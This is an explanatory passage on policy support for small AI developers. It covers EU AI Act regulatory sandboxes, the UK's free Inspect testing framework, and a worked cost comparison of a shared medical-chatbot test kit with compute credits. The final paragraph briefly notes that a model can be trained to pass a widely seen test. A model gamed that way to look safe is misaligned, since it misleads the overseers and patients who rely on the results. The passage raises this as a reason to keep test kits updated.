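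A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a company develops or tests a product with a regulator's guidance. The EU's AI Act requires member states to provide them, with priority for small firms and normally no fee. A company that follows the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith does not face administrative fines under the act, although it remains liable for harm to others. For Minnow, the main benefit is learning which safety work the law requires before paying for it. A sandbox does not supply chips or engineers, and the few people who would otherwise run the tests have to handle the meetings and paperwork.

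Shared safety tools cost almost nothing to give to another user. The UK AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, a free software framework for testing AI models. Developers don't have to apply for it, and no provider can raise its price. It also makes each further test cheaper, whereas a fixed compute credit may only pay for tests that a firm already runs.

A shared tool can be worth its cost even if it saves each firm only a little. Suppose a government spends $500,000 on a test kit for medical chatbots, and forty developers like Minnow use it. If an engineer's time costs $125 an hour, the kit covers its cost by saving each developer 100 hours. The same $500,000 given to Minnow alone as computing power produced $200,000 of new safety computing.

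A general testing kit would miss problems peculiar to one hospital, and making it free won't persuade a developer that never tests its product to start. The kit also needs upkeep, because models change and developers can train a model to pass a test that everybody has seen. If a government funded the first version but not updates, small firms would be relying on results that became less informative every year.
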